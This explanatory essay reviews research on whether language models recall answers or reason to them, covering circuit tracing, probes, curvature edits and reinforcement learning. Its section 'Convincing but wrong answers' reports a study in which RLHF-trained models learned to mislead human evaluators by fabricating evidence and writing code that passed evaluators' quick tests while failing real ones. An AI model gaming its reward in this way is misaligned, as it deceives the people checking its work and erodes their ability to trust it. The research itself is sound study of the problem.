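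The results also don't refute the bag of heuristics for other operations. Feucht and colleagues tested only addition, and Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operation were not important for the other three. A model could therefore use an organised method for addition and a looser set of rules for division.

### Does a lookup table count as recall?

Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 includes a stored link from a final 6 and a final 9 to a sum ending in 5. Ten numbers below 100 end in 6 and ten end in 9, so the same link gives the last digit of 100 different sums, or 200 if it works in either order. A table of 100 digit pairs covers the last digit of all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

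The model recalls memorised facts and reasons from them to the answer. In the same way, a pupil adding on paper recalls the sums of single digits and uses them to work out the total.

Which sums such a procedure can handle depends on what is in its tables. The last-digit table works for numbers of any length, but the size route needs stored ranges, so a model with no range near 40,000 could not use that route to estimate a sum of that size. Like GPT-4 in the base 9 tests, it would have a procedure that works well only under familiar conditions. If each range covered only one pair of numbers, the size route would be a table of whole sums, and the model would be recalling the answer.

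### A number that the model holds but doesn't use

Researchers often look for intermediate results with a probe, a simple formula fitted to predict a quantity from a model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) tested this on small transformers trained to convert numbers to other bases.

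Each question gives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from 0 at the right. The answer is

digit = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For example, 260 in base 7 is 521, because 260 = 5 × 49 + 2 × 7 + 1. To find the middle digit, D is 1, so the formula divides 260 by 7 to get about 37.1, rounds down to 37, and takes the remainder after dividing by 7, which is 2.

The models got 99.83% of answers right on combinations of numbers and bases that were not in their training data. Probes seemed to show that the models followed the formula. A probe could predict Bᴰ almost perfectly from the activity at the position of D, and the quotient N / Bᴰ nearly as well, with a score of 0.96 where 1 is perfect.

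Darade and Thorat next replaced the information that the output positions received from this position with the information from another question. If the output used the quotient there, a different N or B should have changed the answer, but it never did. When only D differed, the model gave the other question's answer 99.84% of the time. The output took only the value of D from that position, even though the quotient was also available there. A wider search suggested that N, B and D reach the output by mostly separate routes and combine there.

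The probes also predicted the quotient fairly well in untrained networks, so much of their success came from the network's design and how the inputs were arranged. The conclusion is narrow because Darade and Thorat did not work out how the output positions calculate the digit, and that calculation could still involve division.

Something similar happens in Llama, a larger model. A probe finds its representations of the months arranged in a circle of 12, but the model doesn't seem to use this circle when it adds. Interventions, such as copying a sum from one prompt to another, therefore give stronger evidence than probes alone.

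### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, Austin. It could also have stored a direct association between the question and its answer, because texts about Texas often mention both cities.

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both reasoning and recall when a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. In their graph of the model's computation, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that makes the model more likely to name a capital. This group and the Texas features together activate features that make the model more likely to say "Austin". The graph also shows a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

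When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, its answer was not a capital.

They then ran the same kind of test as replacing 48 with 50 in the baker's question. In a prompt that mentioned Dallas, they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. If it had relied only on a direct link from Dallas to Austin, changing the state features should not have produced California's capital. Swapping in features for places that are not US states could also change the answer, but some of those features had to be activated more strongly.

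The swap shows that the two-step route can determine the answer, but it doesn't measure how much the shortcut normally contributes. Even if the shortcut alone would have produced "Austin", a large enough change to the state features could override it.

The two-step route is reasoning built from recalled facts, much like addition with a lookup table. It also saves space, because a model can answer the question for 1,000 US cities by storing each city's state and the 50 state capitals. Storing each city's state capital directly would take another 1,000 entries. A model might still do this for well-known cities such as Dallas, so the Dallas question is a poor guide to how a model handles an obscure town.

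### The same route in another model

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They traced the model's own neurons rather than the trained features of a replacement network. Their program picked out 257 influential neurons for the Dallas question. From these, they chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and these 23 fell into the same six groups Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku.

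The order of the layers broadly fits a two-step process. The neurons for Dallas are in layers 0 and 5, and the first neuron for Texas is in layer 6. The neurons that favour naming a capital are in layers 17 to 23, and those for saying "Austin" are in layers 30 and 31. Changing the activity of any group except the one for the word "state" changed the model's answer. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name a state capital other than Austin.

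This is good evidence that the route is not specific to Haiku or to one tracing method. The evidence is not fully independent, because Arora and colleagues looked for the groups the earlier study had described and also held attention fixed when they calculated each neuron's influence.

They also tested 50 questions of this kind. Adjusting a single neuron that normally favours naming a capital switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The model could therefore work out the right state for most of these cities. But the base-digit study showed that a model that has an intermediate result doesn't necessarily use it. The evidence that the model uses the state to find the capital comes mainly from changing the Texas neurons, an experiment that Arora and colleagues report for a single question.

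Neither study measures how often models chain facts in this way. Lindsey and colleagues note that earlier research found internal multi-step reasoning to varying degrees in different contexts. The 50 questions all have the same form and draw on well-known facts, so they are weak evidence about other chains, such as finding the birthplace of a novel's author. A model can fail to complete a chain even if it knows every fact in it, as when Llama found the right sum but failed to convert it to a month.

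### Planning a rhyme

A language model can represent possible rhymes before it writes a line of verse, even though it writes one token at a time. Lindsey and colleagues gave the language model Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line that ended in "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

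These features affected the whole line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the wording so the line could end in "habit". The same kind of intervention had no effect at later positions in the line.

Haiku might have seen a similar couplet in training, so the researchers also added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. Haiku ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time, and the wording usually led up to it. After a line about the moon's gentle light, for example, it wrote about the path of "a lone white rabbit". Haiku is unlikely to have stored a suitable line for each of these combinations, so the planned word seems to act as an intermediate result. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku may have improvised, or the replacement model may have had no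 feature for the planned word.

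## Can recall and reasoning be separated inside a model?

A model that names the capital of the state containing Dallas both recalls facts and combines them. These two abilities might still depend on different parts of the model. Researchers can test this by damaging some parts and measuring which abilities remain, much as neuropsychologists study patients after a stroke. In the most detailed experiment of this kind, researchers used a property of the weights called loss curvature to choose what to damage.

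### Curved and flat directions

Suppose a researcher nudges a model's weights in some direction, for example by raising one weight slightly and lowering two others. If the loss, or prediction error, rises steeply, the direction is highly curved. If the loss hardly changes, the direction is flat. Training leaves the weights near the bottom of a valley, where a nudge of size s raises the loss by about

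½ × curvature × s²

Suppose 10,000 texts all depend on a direction that helps with grammar and has a curvature of 2 for each text. Only one of them, a memorised licence notice, also depends on a second direction, which has a curvature of 100 for that text. A nudge of 0.1 in the grammar direction raises the loss on every text by 0.01. The same nudge in the second direction raises the loss on the licence notice by 0.5 and doesn't change the loss on the other texts. Averaged over all the texts, the curvature of the second direction is only 100 / 10,000 = 0.01, so that direction looks almost flat.

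Earlier studies looked at one example at a time and linked memorisation with high curvature. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, average over many texts and link it with low curvature. They point out that the two findings are compatible, because each memorised text has its own sharp directions, which mostly disappear in an average, while directions that many texts share stay curved.

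### Removing the flat directions

Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature of OLMo 2 7B's feedforward weights from about 20 million tokens of text. They used K-FAC, a simpler version of the EK-FAC method in the Cohere study. K-FAC splits a weight matrix into components, each linking one input pattern to one output pattern. A component's curvature is the strength of its input pattern multiplied by the sensitivity of the loss to its output pattern. If two input patterns have strengths of 2 and 1, and two output patterns have sensitivities of 3 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 6, 3, 2 and 1.

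The researchers kept just enough of the most curved components to make up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. In the small example, they would keep the components with curvatures of 6 and 3. They edited layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32 and did not retrain the model. The table shows how much of its original accuracy the model kept.

| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
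| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Facts from memory ("closed-book") | 74–86% |
| Facts from a text in the prompt ("open-book") | 93–99% |
| Logic | 95–106% |

The lowest figure is for 48-token continuations of training passages, and the 16% is for the last eight tokens of famous quotations. A single wrong token is enough to fail such a test, but the edited model also did badly on a looser test, getting at least three-quarters of the continuation right for only 8.8% of the training passages.

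TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, gives the clearest comparison between recalling facts and reading them in a text. After the edit, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 64.8% when the model had to answer from memory, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page. The edit seems to have damaged the model's ability to recall facts more than its ability to understand and answer questions.

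Accuracy also fell more on rare facts than on common ones. Accuracy on countries' largest cities changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% of its original value. This fits the averaging argument, because a fact that appears in many texts can affect the average curvature much more than one that appears in a few.

The logic results are less uniform than the table suggests. In one task, the model has to track which of three people holds which object after a series of swaps. It scored 34.8% before the edit and 37.2% after, but guessing would give about 33%, so this task can't show whether the edit harmed the model's reasoning. Better evidence comes from Boolean expressions such as "not (True) and False", where accuracy rose from 76.4% to 81.2%, and from puzzles about who is lying, where it stayed at about 82%.

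### The sheep problem

The edit unexpectedly damaged the model's arithmetic. One school mathematics question asks for the total number of sheep in three cities: Seattle has 20, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original model calculated 80 for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, then added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 260. The edited model wrote the same steps and got both multiplications right, but gave the sum as 220.

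Some of its answers followed the original less closely, but other tests also suggest that its main weakness was calculation. Accuracy fell from 29.2% to 11.6% on multi-step sums and from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects. On a harder set of exam questions, the mathematics score fell by about a third, while the computer science score stayed at 26%.

Some reports took this to mean that models memorise arithmetic. Dataconomy's *New research shows AI logic survives even when its memory is erased* (2025) suggests that models may struggle with mathematics because they rely on "memorized facts like '2+2=4' rather than computation". Merullo and colleagues list memorised sums as one possibility. They also found that the model's internal activity lined up with the flat directions more during simple sums than on ordinary text. These sums used only two-digit numbers, so the model could have stored many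 of the answers.

But a direction can be flat because it matters for only a few texts. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a direction helps the model add any two numbers and has a curvature of 2 for the 10 texts that contain sums and 0 for the rest. Its average curvature is 10 × 2 / 10,000 = 0.002, lower than the 0.01 for the memorised licence notice. An edit that removed the flattest directions first would damage the model's general ability to add before it deleted the notice.

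Merullo and colleagues accept that the flat directions may contain precise mechanisms for arithmetic. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary by their employer, Goodfire, describes arithmetic as a blend of memory and computation. Goodfire's later work on Llama found neurons that add by rotation, which supports the idea that at least some models have such mechanisms.

A comparison in the curvature study also counts against the popular reading. The researchers tried an older method, BalancedSubnet, which uses examples of memorised text to learn which individual weights to switch off. It cut recitation of similar passages to 6.0%, nearly as low as the curvature edit did. The model still solved 61.0% of GSM8K's school mathematics questions, compared with 67.5% originally and 44.7% after the curvature edit. A model can therefore lose most of its ability to recite these passages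 and keep most of its arithmetic. The comparison is imperfect because the older method removed less memorised text overall and left 60% of the famous quotations intact.

*CurvDelta* (2026) describes a way to train models on mathematics and programming while changing only flat (low-curvature) directions, so that they forget less of what they already know. The models improved at both skills, which also suggests that flat directions can hold more than memorised text.

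The sheep problem is also compatible with the mixed method in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which adds by combining stored facts about pairs of digits. An edit that damaged those facts would produce wrong sums even if the procedure for combining them survived. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could repeat the edit and test sums of very large numbers, whose answers a model can't have stored whole. If accuracy fell as much on those sums as on small ones, the loss of memorised answers couldn't explain the drop.

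### Damage in both directions

The curvature edit harmed recitation and spared much of logic, but this doesn't prove that the two use different parts of the model. Recitation may just be easier to disrupt. Suppose both abilities depend on the same 100 components, and recitation needs any 90 of them while logic needs any 60. Removing 20 would then stop recitation and leave logic intact.

Neuropsychologists faced the same problem with stroke patients. Some patients understand speech but can hardly produce it, which alone might only mean that speaking is harder than understanding. But other patients speak fluently and understand very little, so a difference in difficulty can't explain both cases. This pattern, in which one kind of damage harms one ability and spares another while a different kind does the reverse, is called a double dissociation.

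Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, report a double dissociation between recall and reasoning in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They recorded the model's activity on 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions, identified layers, attention heads and neurons that were more active or more focused on one kind of question, and then disabled each group.

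| Parts disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall parts | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning parts | −3% | −14% |
| Random parts | −2% | −2% |

This is the right pattern, but the evidence is weak. With 30 questions of each kind, a drop of 15 percentage points is four or five questions. The abstract mentions three families of models, but the experiments it describes use only Qwen, and the conclusion leaves Llama and Mistral for future work.

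The reasoning questions are also mixed. Some are linguistics competition puzzles that require the model to work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. Others give the model two facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, and ask which continent the city is in. A model could answer by recalling that Paris is in Europe. Fartale and colleagues conclude that early layers mainly support recall and deep layers mainly support reasoning. But in their tests, the layers that consistently favoured reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, while layers 19 and 25 favoured recall.

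Even a large and reliable double dissociation would show only that some parts of a model matter more for one set of questions and other parts for the other set. The two sets may differ in vocabulary, length or format as well as in the need to reason, and the parts may be responding to any of these differences.

Even if researchers could disable recall and reasoning independently, that would not prove that they are two separate systems. For example, a model might add by looking up pairs of digits in a stored table. Deleting every entry with a 6 would make it fail at 36 + 59 but not at 34 + 57, and deleting every entry with a 7 instead would do the reverse. Each sum can fail without the other, although the model solves both with the same table and the same procedure.

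### Storing wrong answers

A model may also need its reasoning machinery to recall. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, tested this by making small transformers memorise mistakes. They trained one on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong answers. For example, the training data might give 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. No rule of addition leads to 7143, so the model could produce it only by storing it.

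The model first learned to add. After about 4,000 training steps, it gave the correct first digit even for nearly all the sums whose training answers were wrong. It then began to memorise the wrong answers, and by the end it reproduced almost all of them while still adding new numbers correctly. In the grokking experiments, by contrast, networks memorised first. Du and colleagues don't claim that either order is universal.

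They next looked at the model's intermediate layers to see what it computed before giving a stored wrong answer. They converted its internal activity after the third of its four layers directly into a prediction. This prediction was the first digit of the correct sum about 50% of the time and the first digit of the stored answer about 10% of the time. At the last layer, the prediction almost always matched the stored answer. The model seems to have worked towards the correct sum and then replaced it.

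The activity of single neurons suggests how the model did this. The model had memorised 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, though the correct answer is 7564. Before it memorised this, one neuron was active for totals between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Afterwards, the neuron's activity for this problem had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18, but it responded to other problems much as before. When the researchers restored the earlier activity of the neurons in the later layers, the model lost much of its ability to give the memorised wrong answers but still added new numbers correctly.

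A second experiment tested whether recall depends on intermediate results. Du and colleagues trained a model on invented people, with questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Adam's mentor is Drew, and Drew has a crush on Helen, so the correct answer is Helen. For some questions, the answer in the training data was a random person instead. The model could have stored such an answer by linking the whole question to the wrong name, without identifying Drew.

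The researchers erased the directions in the model's activity that identified the intermediate person. As expected, this reduced the probability of correct answers to new questions. It also substantially reduced the probability of the stored wrong answers, though by less. The model had evidently used the intermediate person as one of several cues for recalling the wrong name.

In these models, researchers could remove stored answers and keep the reasoning, but disrupting the reasoning also impaired recall. The addition model also shows why a double dissociation can mislead. Disabling the attention heads that read the first digits of the two numbers harmed correct addition more than recall of stored answers, while disabling the heads that read the second digits harmed recall more. But many of the same neurons took part in both adding and remembering, so these results don't show that the model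 had a separate system for each.

These models were small, with four or eight layers, and each learned a single task from artificial data. In the curvature study, Merullo and colleagues found something similar in a larger image classifier. They trained it with random labels on 10% of the images, then removed flat directions from two layers. The share of those images that it gave their random label fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the share that it gave their true label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. The classifier had apparently kept its general method while memorising the random labels. Neither experiment shows that a language model stores true facts from the web in this way, because a true fact doesn't have to override a rule.

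### A single direction for reasoning

If recall and reasoning share machinery, something inside the model may still control the balance between them. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a control in the residual stream. This is a direction in the model's activity rather than in its weights, and they found it by subtraction:

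r = average activity on reasoning questions − average activity on memory questions

They then added a multiple of r to the model's activity as it answered. If the averages were (3, 1) for reasoning questions and (1, 2) for memory questions, r would be (2, −1), and adding half of it would change an activity of (1, 2) to (2, 1.5). Adding r moves the model towards its usual state for reasoning questions, and subtracting r moves it towards its usual state for memory questions.

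Hong and colleagues tested four base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They added r for reasoning questions, subtracted it for memory questions, and used separate questions to tune the amount. Accuracy rose in most cases, but the gains varied widely. In Gemma 2 9B, accuracy rose from 29.2% to 44.7% on the reasoning questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad exam benchmark, but only from 61.9% to 63.5% on GSM8K. In Mistral 7B, the gains on the same two tests were about one point each.

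The researchers also pushed the models away from reasoning. Accuracy fell more on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K questions, than on GSM8K itself. They suggest that the models had memorised some of the original questions and could still answer those by recall. The result fits this explanation, but the altered questions also tend to have larger numbers, which may make the models' answers easier to disrupt.

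Another result is weaker evidence than it seems. Hong and colleagues collected 184 questions that Llama 3 8B had answered wrongly and whose position along the direction didn't match their type. After they corrected the position, the model got 21% right. But because all the original answers were wrong, almost any disturbance that changed them would have made some of them right.

A more basic problem is how the questions were labelled. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged how much reasoning each MMLU-Pro question needed, and the researchers labelled other benchmarks as a whole. The direction therefore separates questions that seem to need reasoning from those that seem to need memory, which may not match whether the model reasoned out or recalled its answers. For example, a GSM8K question counts as reasoning even if the model has stored the answer.

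*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) shows how much the wording of the questions could contribute. In a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, a single direction in the model's activity distinguished 200 mathematics questions from 200 factual questions of similar length with 99.75% accuracy. But a program that used only which words each question contained reached 96%, so the direction could mostly reflect the difference in vocabulary between mathematics and trivia.

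Nabi then examined a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning. A newly calculated direction still separated the questions almost perfectly, but its cosine similarity to the old one averaged only 0.45 across the layers, or an angle of about 63°. Imprecise measurement is unlikely to explain the whole change, because two different methods of finding the direction in the original model gave results with an average similarity of 0.85.

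Anyone steering a model during or after such training may therefore have to find the direction repeatedly. Nabi studied only one small model and didn't intervene in its activity, so we can't tell from the rotation whether reinforcement learning changed how the model solves problems.

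## Does reinforcement learning teach models to reason?

Developers usually train a base model further with reinforcement learning (RL), which gives each answer a score, called a reward, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), the reward reflects what people prefer. In RL on checkable answers, a program sets the reward by comparing the answer with a known solution or running the model's code against tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives automatic checking as one reason RL became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

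In reinforcement learning, a person rating answers may prefer a wrong one that reads well, while a program that compares answers with the known solution will reject it.

### From preferences to a reward

RLHF starts with comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, usually on a scale where

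chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / [1 + exp(score of B − score of A)]

If A scores one point more than B, people should pick A about 73% of the time. The reward model stands in for people during the rest of the training, because asking people about every answer would cost too much. The language model then trains to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The weight β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to score highly.

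Suppose a model gives a correct answer 5% of the time and a wrong one 95% of the time, the correct answer earns one more point of reward, and β is 0.25. If training raises the chance of the correct answer to p, the quantity to maximise is

p − 0.25 × [p ln(p / 0.05) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / 0.95)]

This equals 0.05 if the model doesn't change and about 0.25 if it always answers correctly. The maximum is in between, where the slope is zero:

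p / (1 − p) = (0.05 / 0.95) × e^(1 / 0.25)

Since e⁴ is about 54.6, the odds rise from 1 to 19 to about 2.9 to 1, and p is about 74%. With more than two answers, the ideal solution has the same form:

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ideal training therefore reweights answers that the starting model already gives, and an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero.

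This limit is weaker than it sounds, because the softmax gives every text a probability above zero. If β were 0.05, the formula would raise the probability of a one-in-a-million answer to 99.8%. But in practice, the model learns from answers it has written, and it would need about a million attempts to write such an answer once.

The formula also doesn't distinguish reasoning from recall. A rise from 5% to 74% could mean that the model now regularly uses a procedure it used to apply only occasionally, or that it reproduces a stored solution more often.

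### Convincing but wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes answers better or only more persuasive. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models. One read passages of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs.

For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one trained to imitate human judgements of such arguments and the other trained on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated their human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

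The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. For each task, they judged answers to 250 questions from models before and after RLHF, without knowing which model had written them. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
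| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness hardly rose. After training with the task-specific reward model, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the reading answers, which is worse than guessing at random.

The trained reading model fabricated more convincing evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Evaluators found the programming model's tangled code hard to read, so they relied on their own tests, which its wrong programs often passed. In one case, its program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but programs like it usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote.

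As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for actually being correct. These models did become more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So the imperfect reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

Evaluators in the study might have caught more errors with more time, and the programming result shows the effect of a reward that imitates hurried checks, not one based on real preference data. Still, the study shows that an orderly argument from a model trained with RLHF is weak evidence that the model reasoned its way to the answer.

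### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers typically gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A common method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question, then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If one of eight answers is correct, the average reward is 0.125, so the correct answer is 0.875 above average and each wrong answer is 0.125 below.

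If all eight answers are wrong, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing from the question. A model with a 5% chance of success fails all eight times in about 66% of groups (0.95⁸), and that share approaches 100% as the chance of success approaches zero. The starting model therefore matters even when developers drop the KL penalty, as they often do in this kind of training.

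Checking only the final answer also leaves the steps unchecked. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) trained a model to find the longest increasing subsequence of a list, which for 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 has three numbers, such as 1, 4, 5. (RLVR is "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RL on checkable answers.) With an extra reward for format, nearly all of the model's responses contained Python code, up from 35.1%, but the model didn't work through the code to get its answer. With a reward for the answer alone, its responses became short and its accuracy was similar, so the code made the responses look more like reasoning without making them more accurate. The paper suggests that both versions relied on similar heuristics.

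### Can the base model already solve the problems?

A model that succeeds only occasionally will look incapable if researchers sample one answer per question. They therefore also use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample has a chance p of success,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 5%, pass@1 is 5% and pass@64 is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare several families of models before and after RL on checkable answers, testing them on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one sample per question, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about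 9% more problems than its trained version with 128 samples per problem.

In one of the researchers' training runs, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. On AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, a base model could solve almost all the problems that its trained version could. The researchers conclude that this kind of training helps a model find correct solutions faster but doesn't give it new ways to reason.

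To test whether the base model could already produce the trained model's solutions, researchers calculated the probability the base model assigned to them. These probabilities were high, similar to those of the base model's own most typical answers. But the test covered only two problems, with 16 answers from each model.

The same study also tested distillation, which trains one model on solutions written by a stronger one. A distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved more problems than its base model at every k plotted. This fits the argument about sampling, because distillation trains the model on solutions it might never have written itself.

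### What pass@k can and cannot show

The crossing curves do not prove that training destroyed an ability. Take a test with only two problems:

| Model | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

The trained model does much better when it gets only one attempt. At k = 256, it looks much worse, because it now solves problem B only once in 1,000 attempts. With 2,560 attempts, its chance of solving B would be back above 90%, so whether a problem is "solvable" in this sense depends on the number of attempts.

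A model could also reach a correct answer by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked answers at random would have about a 23% chance of getting a given question right within 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest questions. On GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest questions it got right. On AIME 2024, it had at least one for five of six questions, after they set aside an unclear case. Their programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, since random code doesn't pass a full set of tests.

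But a sound solution may still be recalled from training texts. Many of the base models in the study are from the Qwen2.5 family, and some of those models can recite questions from the same benchmarks. If a base model occasionally recites a published solution, pass@k counts the problem as one it can solve. A high pass@k shows that the model can produce correct answers when sampled repeatedly, but not how it arrives at them.

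The measure also assumes that something can identify the correct sample, which a user may be unable to do. Making a rare success reliable is therefore a real improvement, even if it doesn't expand what the model could in principle produce.

### Problems solved only after training

*ProRL* (2025), a study of prolonged reinforcement learning, argued against the idea that the base model sets the limit, and reported problems that models solved only after long training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) looked for such problems by selecting those that a starting model failed in all 256 attempts. During training, the model began to solve some of them, both among questions like the training ones and on a separate benchmark. But as training continued, it could no longer solve a growing number of problems that it had been able to solve, which increasingly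 offset the gains.

Part of this gain could be chance. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem fails 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. If researchers sampled the base model another 256 times, it would solve about 40% of the such problems it had failed before, with no further training. To measure the effect of training, they would need to subtract the problems that the base model solves only in a second set of attempts.

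Another experiment in the same paper avoids this difficulty by comparing whole benchmarks rather than problems chosen for their bad results. The researchers updated a model only on questions where all eight of its sampled answers had been wrong. In other runs, they used questions with one, four or eight correct answers. Training on the all-wrong group raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, which is better evidence that training can extend what a model solves.

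*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends counting the problems a model loses the ability to solve during training, since an average can hide these losses behind gains. The paper's training method helps mostly by preventing such losses. It says that solving problems the base model can't solve takes something more, such as distillation, search or a curriculum that controls the difficulty of the training questions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

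The disagreement is therefore partly about the kind of training. Yue and colleagues' results hold for the methods and amounts of training they tested, and they say that more training or better exploration might change the outcome.

### How little it takes to bring reasoning out

If a base model can already reason, a cue might be enough to make it do so. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a base model can do almost as well as the version trained with reinforcement learning if researchers choose just the first two tokens of its answer. The researchers also made an arbitrary token trigger reasoning by substituting it for an existing cue in the training data. Two tokens can't contain a method for solving a mathematics problem, so in these cases the base model must already have had whatever method it used.

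Studies of models' internal activity mostly agree. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changed which answers a model gave but did not change its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) followed models as they learned noughts and crosses by reinforcement learning. The models played much better afterwards, but the paper concludes that they had learned to exploit what was already in the input rather than to reason beyond it. They had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about large models.

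*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found two stages of learning. A short run mainly taught the model to format its answers, and about 86% of the strengthening of its internal features happened in the first 50 steps. The researchers then restarted training from an apparent plateau and continued for 2,000 steps. Accuracy under lenient scoring rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they consider a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

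They also identified a small set of features that the model needed for arithmetic reasoning. Removing these features greatly reduced the model's accuracy in mathematics, but adding them to the base model recovered only a small part of the gain from training. If training had only switched on a fixed signal, adding that signal should have recovered more of the gain. The researchers suggest that reasoning depends on a process the model has to sustain from step to step.

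### When random rewards raised scores

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has, it might work even without correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing correct rewards with bad ones when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that already had extra training in mathematics. Before the experiment, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

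| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Nothing: a coin toss decided | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

A reward decided by a coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from it. The same random rewards had little effect on Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse.

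Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code in its solutions, although it could not run it. It did so in 65% of its answers, and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with the bad rewards, about 90% or more of its answers contained code. Shao and colleagues suggest that this training strengthened a useful habit the model had learned in pretraining.

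Writing code more often can't account for the whole gain. If the model had written code 90% of the time, with the same accuracy as before on answers with and without code, it would have scored 0.9 × 60.9 + 0.1 × 28.0 ≈ 57.6%, a gain of about 8 points rather than 21. Its accuracy must also have improved on at least one of the two kinds of answer.

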